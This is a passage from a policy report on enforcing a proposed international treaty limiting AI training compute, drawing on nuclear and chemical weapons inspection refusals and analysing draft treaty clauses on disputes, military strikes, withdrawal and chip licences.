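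Taiwan can already block some sales, since its exporters need permits to ship advanced technology to companies on a government list. It added the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC to that list in June 2025. The United States also has influence over sales because TSMC depends on American technology. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter restricting sales of certain advanced chips to Chinese customers, and TSMC stopped the shipments within days. Either government could therefore cut off a buyer quickly, but blocking sales would not stop someone from training a model on chips they already had.

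### When the data centre, its owner and its user are in different countries

Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a developer in London uses it over the internet to train a model. Three governments have some control over the run:

| State | Connection | How it could stop the run | What it could open to inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | The building is there | Order the operator to stop, or cut the power | The data centre |
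| United States | The owner is American | Order the owner to cut the developer off | Records at the owner's American offices |
| United Kingdom | The developer is there | Order the developer to stop, if it had a suitable law | The developer's offices |

The Director-General should address the request to the UAE, because only the UAE can both shut the data centre and let inspectors into it. International law generally forbids a state from sending its police or inspectors into another country without permission. American officials could give orders to the owner's managers in the United States, but they couldn't enter the data centre unless the UAE agreed.

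The other two governments should get the request at the same time. The owner may be able to cut off the developer remotely within minutes, which would be faster than sending police. Britain would have to stop the developer from taking a saved copy of the half-trained model and continuing to train it elsewhere. The treaty should give each of the three states its own duty to act. Otherwise each could wait for the others and later claim that the run was someone else's responsibility.

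If the UAE had not joined the treaty, it would have no duty to answer, and the request should go first to the United States. The American government has power over both the chips and their owner, because exporting advanced chips to the Gulf can require its permission. In 2024 the Commerce Department created a programme that lets approved foreign data centres import such chips more easily if they accept on-site reviews by American officials. The department could add a condition that operators obey pause orders. The UAE accepted a similar bargain in 2009, when it gave up uranium enrichment in a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States.

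Differences between the three countries' laws would usually cause less trouble for a pause than for an inspection. If American law forbids a run that UAE law permits, the owner can obey both by stopping the run. The laws would conflict only if the UAE required the run to continue, for example because a state company had paid for it. In an inspection, one government may demand records that another forbids the company to hand over.

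In April 2024 EU officials investigating possible Chinese subsidies inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded staff emails stored on servers in China, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026). Nuctech argued that Chinese laws on data security, personal information and state secrets restricted the transfer, according to A&O Shearman. EU judges twice refused to suspend the demand, mainly because Nuctech had not shown that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm.

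On 15 May 2026 China's Ministry of Justice forbade any organisation or person to help carry out the EU's demand. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026) suggests that this is unlikely to change the EU courts' approach. In earlier subsidy cases, the Commission drew unfavourable conclusions when Chinese banks withheld records, and the courts largely supported it. Similarly, the US Supreme Court held in a 1987 case about a light aeroplane crash that a French law against disclosure did not prevent American courts from ordering a French manufacturer to produce documents.

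An AI agency could follow the Commission and presume that a run broke the rules if the company withheld its records. This would discourage governments from passing secrecy laws to protect violators, but it could punish a company for obeying local law. It would be fairer to remove the conflict in advance. Each member could promise to exempt treaty inspections from its secrecy, export and blocking laws, and write the exemption into its implementing law. In the Abu Dhabi case, the American exemption might have to cover export controls on the model's weights.

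## What happened when states refused nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors

A host state can pass every law that a treaty requires and then refuse to let inspectors in. North Korea, Iraq, Syria, Iran and Russia all accepted nuclear or chemical weapons inspections and later refused or obstructed them. Their cases are the best available evidence of what might happen if a state refused a request about AI. They are an unrepresentative sample, because refusals get far more attention than ordinary cooperation.

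### North Korea

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, requiring it to declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors soon found that the plutonium it had declared didn't match its nuclear waste, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The country had apparently made more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused to let inspectors see two sites that looked like waste stores and could have settled the question.

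The agency's officials first suggested an informal visit, which they thought would be less dramatic than a special inspection. The IAEA noted at the time that nobody had ever used a special inspection at an undeclared site. When the informal approach failed, the Director General formally requested access on 9 February 1993. The Board looked at American satellite photographs and decided that access was "essential and urgent", the formula described earlier.

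North Korea said the sites were military and refused. On 12 March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA Board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council on 1 April, 51 days after the request. According to the IAEA, the Director General told North Korea's representative a week later that the agency would consider arrangements to protect any military aspects of the sites. On 11 May the Security Council, with China abstaining, called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions.

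In June 1993 North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE International. For the next year it let inspectors do little more than maintain their cameras and seals. In May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon, in a way that kept the agency from determining how much plutonium the reactor had produced.

The United States considered bombing the reactor but made a deal instead. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and the United States promised to arrange new reactors that would be harder to use for weapons. North Korea didn't have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until the new reactors were well advanced. IAEA staff stayed at Yongbyon to check the freeze, but 17 rounds of technical talks made no progress on the main questions left over from 1993.

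The Agreed Framework broke down in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and suspended the fuel oil shipments provided under the deal. North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, expelled its inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed to need only one more day because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Agreed Framework had kept the reactor at Yongbyon shut for eight years, but the IAEA never resolved its questions about North Korea's plutonium.

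### Iraq

No state has had a stricter duty to admit inspectors than Iraq did after its defeat in Kuwait in 1991. The UN Security Council used Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it give binding orders, to require Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Sanctions would stay in place until Iraq complied. The IAEA and a new UN commission had the right to go anywhere and see any record.

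Iraq accepted these terms and then obstructed them. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors chased trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment. That September they held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors wouldn't hand back documents about nuclear weapons. The next summer, inspectors waited outside the agriculture ministry for more than two weeks and left without getting in.

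The inspectors still found a great deal and supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons, after inspectors traced its imports of material for growing bacteria and the official who had run the weapons programmes defected. Before the war, the IAEA had routinely inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites without discovering its secret nuclear programme.

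The United States and its allies backed the inspectors with force. Air strikes in January 1993 helped persuade Iraq to let UN flights resume. In December 1998, after Iraq had stopped cooperating, the inspectors left, and just afterward the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. Iraq didn't let inspectors back for nearly four years. They returned in November 2002 under threat of invasion, made more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003.

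An American-led survey concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and ended its nuclear programme that year. Troops did find about 5,000 chemical munitions left over from before 1991. Saddam Hussein had apparently obstructed inspectors partly to keep Iran guessing about Iraq's weapons and partly to protect his own security. His security concern had some basis, because American officials acknowledged in 1999 that their spies had worked under cover on the inspection teams.

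Foreign governments took Iraq's years of obstructing inspectors as evidence that it was hiding weapons. An AI agency could make the same mistake if it treated a state's refusal to open a data centre as proof of a banned training run. The 2003 inspections also show that inspectors can be right and still not change what a powerful government does.

### Syria

Syria broke both its nuclear and its chemical weapons obligations. As a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it had to declare any reactor it built. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the eastern province of Deir el-Zour. The building turned out to be an undeclared reactor that North Korea had helped build. Syria cleared the ruins, allowed the IAEA one visit in June 2008, and then refused to let inspectors return or see three other sites they thought were connected.

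The agency never requested a special inspection, perhaps because Syria would probably have refused. The Board found Syria in breach in June 2011 and reported it to the UN Security Council, which did nothing. Russia and China had voted against reporting Syria.

Inspectors got answers only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government let them in. They found buried parts of the reactor and 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, much of it made into fuel rods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026). The Board closed the case unanimously on 9 September 2026, 19 years after the bombing.

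Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid American air strikes after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed more than 1,000 people, as The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) recounts. It declared 26 locations and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals within a year. The threat of force, combined with pressure from Syria's ally Russia, achieved this much. But Syria had hidden part of its programme, obstructed inspectors who looked for it, and continued to use chemical weapons.

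In 2020 OPCW investigators found the Syrian air force responsible for three chemical attacks. The agency's Executive Council set out measures for Syria to take, but Syria didn't complete them, according to HSToday. In April 2021 the member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, DW reported. Syria could no longer vote in the OPCW, stand for its council or hold office. No member had lost these rights before. The penalty was mild for killing people with nerve gas, and nothing suggests that it changed Assad's behaviour.

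As with the reactor, Syria began to cooperate only under a new government. Inspectors now have a permanent presence there, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced that they had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. The agency restored Syria's voting rights in July. It suspects about 100 sites exist beyond the 26 that Assad declared, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

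### Iran

Iran has had a safeguards agreement since 1974. Under the nuclear deal it made with six other countries in 2015, it also accepted wider inspections and limits on its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, although IAEA reports showed Iran complying, and reimposed its own sanctions. Wasil and colleagues describe how Iran gradually stopped complying with the deal as these sanctions tightened. In February 2021 it stopped applying its Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

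The agency was also asking Iran to explain signs of nuclear material at places it had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by not cooperating with that investigation. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, whose Director General replied that a state can't suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

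Britain, France and Germany responded by using snapback, an unusual clause in the UN Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal. The resolution lifted earlier UN sanctions but let any country in the deal report a serious breach by Iran. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China couldn't use their vetoes to protect Iran. The three governments triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, less than two months before it expired. Only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, so the sanctions returned.

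Six resolutions came back into effect at the end of September. They require Iran to stop enriching uranium and the IAEA to verify that it has. Russia, China and Iran reject them as invalid.

Snapback restored the penalties quickly but didn't restore the inspections. In September 2025 Iran and the agency had agreed in Cairo on steps to resume them, and by November inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged sites in Tehran, according to the IAEA (2025). But on 20 November the Board passed another resolution demanding information, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more.

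Damage from the June 2025 strikes explains only part of the inspectors' loss of access in Iran. Thirteen of the country's 22 declared nuclear facilities escaped the strikes, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Three of the 13 are at the Bushehr power plant, which inspectors visited in June 2026. Inspectors had no access to the other ten during the period the document covers.

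On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The agency's Statute had required this step since the June 2025 finding. The four Western governments behind the resolution said the Board had waited to give Iran more chances to cooperate, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any new measure, so the Security Council will probably do nothing, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes.

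Inspectors visited only Bushehr in the following quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). In a November report, the IAEA encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps" (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran's president had said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. On 29 November, its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency couldn't demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

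Nobody outside Iran knows what has happened to its most highly enriched uranium. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for about ten nuclear weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The IAEA had checked nearly all of it. In February 2026, the agency saw regular traffic in satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but it couldn't tell what the vehicles were carrying. The bombing badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants and ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium.

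### Russia and New START

Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia each had to limit their deployed long-range nuclear warheads to 1,550 and admit the other's inspectors. They carried out 328 inspections before pausing them in March 2020 because of COVID-19. In August 2022, when the United States wanted to resume inspections, Russia declared its bases temporarily exempt. It complained that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching American bases.

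The treaty had no agency or council to hear the dispute. Its commission worked by consensus, and Russia refused to meet. The US State Department told Congress in January 2023 that Russia was in breach. The next month President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States then withheld its own data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's limits on weapons.

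New START inspections never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The United States could still count missile silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile, which inspectors used to check. By early 2025 the State Department could say only that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit during 2024 and might have gone slightly over it. The evidence still doesn't point to a large Russian build-up while the treaty was in force.

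### The inspections that nobody hears about

Very few of the visits IAEA inspectors made in 2023 and 2024 were reported in the news. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 locations, under agreements with 190 states. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at such locations in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Some governments have also been open about past violations. Romania's communist government secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium in the 1980s. After the revolution, the new government invited the agency to carry out a special inspection in 1992, which confirmed the breach.

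South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It disclosed this in March 1993, eight days before the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council. South Africa let inspectors go anywhere and read the enrichment plant's operating records. Even with this access, they took about two years to satisfy themselves that it had declared all its uranium.

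We can't judge from the famous refusals how often states refuse. The IAEA's Board has reported six states to the UN Security Council for breaking safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. That is about 3% of the states with agreements, and Romania and Libya had reported their own violations. A government thinking of joining an AI treaty could reasonably expect most members to admit inspectors most of the time.

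But the record of ordinary inspections also overstates how well states cooperate. Most inspections are planned visits to declared sites, where the host has little to hide. Only 183 of the 3,011 verifications in 2018, about 6%, were visits with at most 24 hours' notice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. Undetected violations count as compliance, as Iraq's did before 1991. Agencies may also avoid making requests they expect a state to refuse, which would reduce the number of recorded refusals.

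The main question about a control request is how states respond when they would lose something important by complying, and there is little evidence on this. For example, there are two well-known cases of special inspections: Romania's government, which had nothing to lose, accepted one, and North Korea's, which had a weapons programme to protect, refused.

### What legal authority, information and power each contributed

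Stronger legal powers didn't reliably get inspectors access. Iraq had the strictest duties but obstructed inspectors for years, while Romania and South Africa gave far more access than their agreements required. Clear powers did, however, make it easier to establish a breach. With a formal request and a formal refusal, the Board needed only 51 days to report North Korea. In Syria, where the agency never made such a request, the Board didn't report the reactor until about three years after the last visit.

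| Refusal | First formal response | Time between them | When outsiders got an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, February 1993 | Report to the Security Council | 51 days | Partly in 2006, from its nuclear test |
| Iraq, June 1991 | New Security Council resolution | 7 weeks | 2004 |
| Syria's reactor, 2008 | Report to the Security Council | 3 years | 2025–26 |
| Syria's chemical weapons, 2013 | Loss of voting rights | 7½ years | Still emerging |
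| Iran, July 2025 | Return of UN sanctions | 3 months | Not yet |
| Russia, August 2022 | American finding of a breach | 5 months | Not before the treaty expired |

Even the fastest response in the table took longer than a large training run might take. A treaty that relied on penalties after a refusal would therefore usually fail to stop the current run, though it might discourage the next one.

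Several of the cases began with information from outside the official inspections. An exile group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002, and Syria's reactor became public when it was bombed. But in North Korea, the agency's own measurements revealed the discrepancy. Physical evidence also survived long delays. Inspectors could still weigh Syria's uranium 19 years later, whereas computer records are easy to delete.

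The UN Security Council acted when its permanent members agreed, as on Iraq in 1991 and on Iran between 2006 and 2010, but did nothing when Russia or China protected the state, as with Syria in 2011. The snapback clause once restored sanctions despite such protection, but only because the Council had imposed them years earlier and agreed in advance how they would return.

Threats of force gained inspectors more access than the use of force did. The threat of attack brought inspectors back to Iraq in 2002 and led Syria to join the chemical weapons treaty in 2013. The bombings of Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025 were both followed by a long loss of access. The January 1993 strikes on Iraq are a partial exception, and threats are only credible if governments sometimes carry them out. Still, if governments enforced an AI agreement by bombing a data centre as a last resort, they would probably know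 less about the country's remaining chips afterwards.

### If the host is the United States or China

Most of the pressure used in these cases could not be used against the United States or China. Each can veto Security Council sanctions, and each has nuclear weapons, so threatening to bomb its data centres would risk nuclear war. It would also be unwise to rely on a new government opening the sites, as new governments did in Syria and Romania. The lessons about coercion apply more to smaller host states, though much still depends on whether a permanent member of the Security Council protects them.

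New START is the closest precedent for an agreement between the United States and China. When Russia refused inspections, the United States could only withdraw its own cooperation. If China closed its data centres to inspectors, the United States could do the same and allow American companies to resume large training runs. That threat would matter only if China feared American AI progress more than it valued its own freedom to train. Each government could also hurt the other by restricting trade, for example in chips or rare metals.

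The two countries would also find it harder than Washington and Moscow to keep to their limits without inspections. After 2022, Russia and the United States could at least watch each other's silos from space. Satellite images of data centres would reveal much less, so if inspections stopped, each side might assume within weeks that the other was exceeding its limits.

Several practical lessons do carry over. North Korea unloaded its reactor during the argument over access, which is a good reason for a duty to preserve records that starts at the agency's first contact. The treaty should set the terms of managed access for military sites in advance, so that the agency doesn't have to offer it after a refusal. Spying under cover of inspections would be especially damaging, because either government could use it as a reason to end them.

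A new president took the United States out of the 2015 Iran deal while Iran was complying with it. Before shutting down any training runs in exchange for an American promise, China would have to consider that a later president might abandon it.

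## What the draft AI agreements provide when a state refuses

If a government refused a request under MIRI's drafts, three articles would apply. Article XI covers disputes and penalties, Article XII lets other states use sabotage and military force, and Article XV covers withdrawal. In the November draft, the mild penalties in Article XI need the agreement of both the United States and China, but any party can launch a strike under Article XII without anyone else's approval.

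### Disputes and penalties

If Argentina complained that a warehouse in Brazil was using as much power as a data centre, Brazil would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain the power use. A banned training run could finish in that time, so Argentina would be wise to request a challenge inspection at once.

If Brazil's explanation doesn't settle the matter, Argentina can take it to the Executive Council. The council can have the technical body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. Scher and colleagues hope short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before using force, but Article XI sets no deadline for the ruling itself.

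If the council finds a breach, it can require more monitoring, restrict Brazil's AI work or require Brazil to give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend action under Article XII, though other governments would probably remain free to decline. Losing chips would be a far heavier penalty than losing a vote, which was Syria's penalty in the OPCW. But Brazil would have to hand the chips over, and a government that refuses to admit inspectors may also refuse to do that.

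Under the November draft, a finding needs the consent of the United States and China, the council's only initial members. They could rule against Brazil, for example, which has no vote. The United States could block a finding against itself, because the draft doesn't exclude an accused member from the decision. It could also block a finding against an ally.

The voting rules in Article III of the September draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let a majority of the 15-member council find the United States in breach over its objection. That would settle the legal question, but the council would still have no way to take American chips.

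Scher and colleagues suggest that the council could take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. In the November draft, either of the two members could block that referral. Another country could still raise the case at the Security Council, but either of the two could veto any enforcement measure there.

### Sabotage and military strikes

Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to. These can include hacking a training run, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. The party doesn't need a finding under Article XI first, so the American veto would block an order to accept more monitoring but not an air strike, although American nuclear weapons would probably deter one.

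The draft makes such actions a last resort. A government should normally try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or the Security Council first, and its actions must be necessary and proportionate. It must publish its reasons, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or use the action as a pretext for regime change. But the government can skip the milder steps in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". Since 10,000 H100s can reach the ceiling in 28 hours, a government could describe almost any suspected training run as time-sensitive.

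The trigger for an attack is also low. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence, so evidence of an unapproved run just above 10^22 FLOP on 16 H100s might be enough. Bombing a building over such a run would surely be disproportionate, but the council reviews the attacker's judgement on that only afterwards.

The review in the November draft has the same weakness as Article XI. If the United States bombed the Brazilian warehouse, it could block a finding that the strike was unjustified. Article XII of the September draft, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is somewhat better because the council decides by majority and reports its review to all the parties. Brazil could also complain under Article XI about the misuse of force.

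### Whether a treaty can authorise force

The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* lists three lawful grounds for force: the consent of the affected state, Security Council authorisation, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack.

Article XII relies on self-defence, on the grounds that a superintelligence would threaten every state, and so quickly that waiting for an attack would be fatal. But training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Governments disagree about how early a state may act against an expected attack, and even a generous view requires the attack to be imminent. Article XII requires only that the banned AI work be under way or imminent. If that were enough, a state could use the same reasoning to justify bombing a rival's laboratory that worked on almost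 any dangerous technology.

Consent might be a better basis, at least against parties, since by joining, Brazil would have agreed in advance that others could act against its data centres. Lawyers have argued over a similar question in West Africa, where a 1999 protocol lets the regional organisation ECOWAS intervene in its member states. Opinio Juris' *An Option for ECOWAS* (2024) sets out the view that such clauses are invalid. On this view, a government can invite foreign troops in, but it can't authorise them to come later against its will. The ban on force is a peremptory norm, meaning states can't agree to set it aside, and duties under the Charter prevail over those in other treaties.

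Opinio Juris then defends the opposite conclusion, that ECOWAS could treat Niger as having consented to intervention because Niger had accepted the protocol and had not begun to withdraw. Birath argues that interventions in Liberia, Sierra Leone and The Gambia support a practice of intervention by prior consent, and that the ECOWAS treaties can be read consistently with the Charter. The disagreement is over whether consent given in a treaty still counts if the government objects at the time of the intervention.

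Even if it does count, it wouldn't help with countries that never joined, because treaties don't bind non-parties. An attack on a non-party would be lawful only with the Security Council's approval or a valid claim of self-defence. The parties could promise not to retaliate against the attacker, as Article XII provides, but that would not make the attack lawful.

Some kinds of sabotage raise fewer legal problems. The Lieber Institute article says that corrupting a rival's AI training data is unlikely to amount to a use of force, although it might break other rules. A missile strike clearly would be a use of force. According to Just Security, when Iran struck the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in 2026, hitting data centres among other targets, it started an international armed conflict with each of them. A similar strike would have the same legal effect even if a treaty called it "protective".

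Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran and Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, as precedents. These show that governments are willing to use such methods, but not that the methods are legal. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the American attack on Iran in 2026 had neither Security Council authorisation nor a valid claim of self-defence. A strike on a data centre would face the same objection.

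### MIRI's case for writing it down

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement could leave the threat of force unstated, as similar agreements often do. They prefer to state it because they think the deterrent is central to the agreement and works better if everyone understands it. They also say an explicit clause can limit abuse by describing when force is acceptable.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) instead describes a deterrent that needs no treaty clause. Major powers could sabotage one another's AI projects, and knowing this might discourage them from starting dangerous ones. The paper presents this as an analysis of how states may behave, not as a call for attacks.

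MIRI is probably right that a written rule would help a government understand which projects might provoke an attack. But in *The Coalition* (2025), MIRI doubts that deterrence alone can prevent superintelligence, because some powerful actors may want to win the race whatever the risk. It compares the agreement to a wartime alliance that has to defeat a threat. If deterrence is not enough, governments would sometimes have to carry out the attacks, and the limits on abuse would matter more than how clear the warning is. Those limits are weakest for the United States and China, which could block any finding against themselves.

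An open clause might also make some countries less willing to join. By joining, Brazil, for example, would accept in writing that other states could bomb it based on their own reading of the evidence. But staying out would hardly make it safer, since Article XII also applies to non-parties.

### Leaving the agreement

Under Article XV, a state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The council has no vote on that decision. The state must give 12 months' notice and spend that time making itself unable to train dangerous AI. This includes permanently disabling every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and its advanced chip-making equipment, or moving them to places under council-approved control. After it leaves, other states may still use force against it under Article XII.

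By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal. Scher and colleagues say they found no real precedent for the duty to give up the hardware. That duty would be useful if a state obeyed it, but a government that wanted to race would have little reason to give notice and surrender its chips. It could stop cooperating without formally withdrawing, as Russia did under New START, and keep the chips. The clause would work best on a smaller state that depended on the others for trade, and worst on the two countries with the most chips.

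Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, in case an outsider that was well behind in AI obtains enough chips to catch up and begins building a data centre for them. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members need to be able to leave within that time to stay ahead. MIRI instead wants a long notice period, to stop the departing state from racing. An agreement could allow a quick temporary suspension if an outsider is catching up and require a slow procedure for permanent withdrawal.

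If every country able to build advanced AI had joined, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can usually leave a treaty that has no such clause only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal, the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw, or all the parties agree. A state can also leave, under strict conditions, after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks the emergence of an outsider close to overtaking the members might meet those conditions.

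### What remains against the United States or China

If the United States kept inspectors out of a data centre in Texas and blocked every decision in the council, China would still have several options.

It could withhold its inspector's signature from new American runs, though this would matter only if the United States still obeyed the approval rules.

China could also suspend its own obligations, which the Vienna Convention allows after a serious breach that radically changes every party's position. Arms control is the usual example. But Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States might fear a renewed race less than China would. China could begin with a smaller step, such as withholding data while keeping to the limits.

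Cutting off chips would work better against China than against the United States. According to MIRI, American companies design most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. The United States and its allies could therefore restrict China's supply, but China could not restrict theirs. Taiwan and the Netherlands could cut off the United States if they were willing to confront the country that protects them. Any cutoff would take effect slowly, because chips already installed would keep working for years.

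Any government can impose its own trade, financial and visa restrictions without a finding by the council. It can also publish what it knows. China, for example, could release whatever the technical body had given it about the Texas site. Article XIII also lets the Director-General publish detailed information if this may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. The United States could try to veto publication, but it couldn't withdraw a document that had already been published.

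Finke expects the main reason for great powers to comply to be avoiding damage to their reputations. This is weak protection for an agreement meant to prevent human extinction, because reputation matters most to countries that need each other's trade. Finke notes that it is uncertain whether a country with advanced AI would still gain much from trade.

### Penalties that need no finding of guilt

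A penalty could instead take effect by default. The United States can block a finding because nothing happens unless the council agrees. If a permission lapsed whenever inspectors lacked access, a state that refused them would lose the permission even if the council were deadlocked.

| Design | What sets it off | Who can prevent it | If the authority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip deliveries that depend on inspection | Inspectors report that they lack access | The supplying governments | The host waits for new chips but can use its old ones |
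| Chips with expiring licences | A government doesn't renew its approval | Nobody else, if every approval is required | Lawful AI services stop along with the suspected run |
| Chips kept in a third country | The owner leaves the agreement | The third country | The owner loses access, and possibly the chips |
| Sanctions that return automatically | A complaint, followed by a waiting period | A vote to keep the sanctions lifted | Trade suffers well beyond AI |

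Conditional deliveries are the simplest design because exporting governments already license chip sales. A mistake would also be fairly cheap. If an agency wrongly delayed 10,000 H100s for 90 days, the buyer would lose computing time worth about $43 million at $2 per chip-hour. But the delay would not stop a computing run using chips the country already had. Under MIRI's proposal, members would also get access to the coalition's own computing clusters, which the coalition could presumably withdraw much faster.

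Licences could stop a run already under way. Scher and colleagues suggest chips that keep working only while several governments approve, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists revoking computing licences among possible penalties for violators. How short a licence must be depends on the number of chips and the computation limit. With a 30-day licence, 10,000 H100s could do up to 26 times the computation that MIRI's ceiling allows before they stopped. A daily licence would keep them just below the ceiling, but 100,000 H100s would need a licence of less than three hours. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s take about 12 days to reach, a weekly licence would be short enough.

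This is the only one of these designs that would put much pressure on both the United States and China. It would also let either country shut down the other's AI services during an unrelated trade dispute, and a technical fault could do the same. If the licences covered a million chips, a wrongful shutdown would waste about $48 million of computing a day, besides harming hospitals and other users. Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would permanently disable the other side's clusters. Using such a switch by mistake on 10,000 H100s would destroy more than $300 million of hardware, at their price of about $500,000 for 16 chips. An expiring licence is much safer because the authority can correct an error by renewing it. Chips secure enough for either method are probably years away.

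Keeping chips in a third country avoids that technical problem, because its government could cut the power or seize the hardware. Both powers would have to trust that government not to take sides or give in to threats. Someone else's war could also destroy the chips, as the Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf show.

An AI agreement could follow the snapback clause that restored UN sanctions on Iran. It could list the penalties in advance and impose them 30 days after a complaint unless the council voted to keep them lifted. If that vote required the support of both the United States and China, either could restore the sanctions by withholding it. The accused state would lose its veto, but the accuser would gain almost complete control, and a false accusation could harm businesses and workers with no connection to AI. Requiring a few other members to support the complaint would reduce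 that risk. The sanctions could also expire after 60 days unless inspectors confirmed that they still lacked access, so an innocent state could end them by letting inspectors in.

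## Why governments accept a treaty and then do not comply

Penalties can influence a government that is deciding whether to break a treaty. They have less effect on a government that lacks the means to comply, or one that inherited the treaty and never agreed with it. Scholars have argued since the 1990s about which of these failures matters most. The answer affects how to design an AI agreement, because unintended failures require clear rules and outside help, while deliberate ones require inspectors and sanctions.

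### Five stages from a signature to a result

Suppose governments agree to ban training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Each government could succeed or fail at five stages:

- Signing signals support but creates almost no duties.
- Ratifying makes the ban binding on the state.
- Implementing gives officials the laws, staff and money to enforce it.
- Complying means that no banned run takes place.
- Achieving the aim means that nobody builds a dangerous model, whether in a banned run or a permitted one.

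A state can comply without completing the earlier stages. The United States signed the nuclear test ban in 1996, and although the Senate rejected it in 1999, the country carried out no nuclear test explosion in the next 25 years. A country with no large data centres would comply with the FLOP ban without changing anything.

States can also comply with a treaty without achieving its aim. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the international whaling convention, whose members obeyed their quotas while whale numbers collapsed, because the quotas were too high. As training methods improve, a fixed FLOP limit could fail in the same way.

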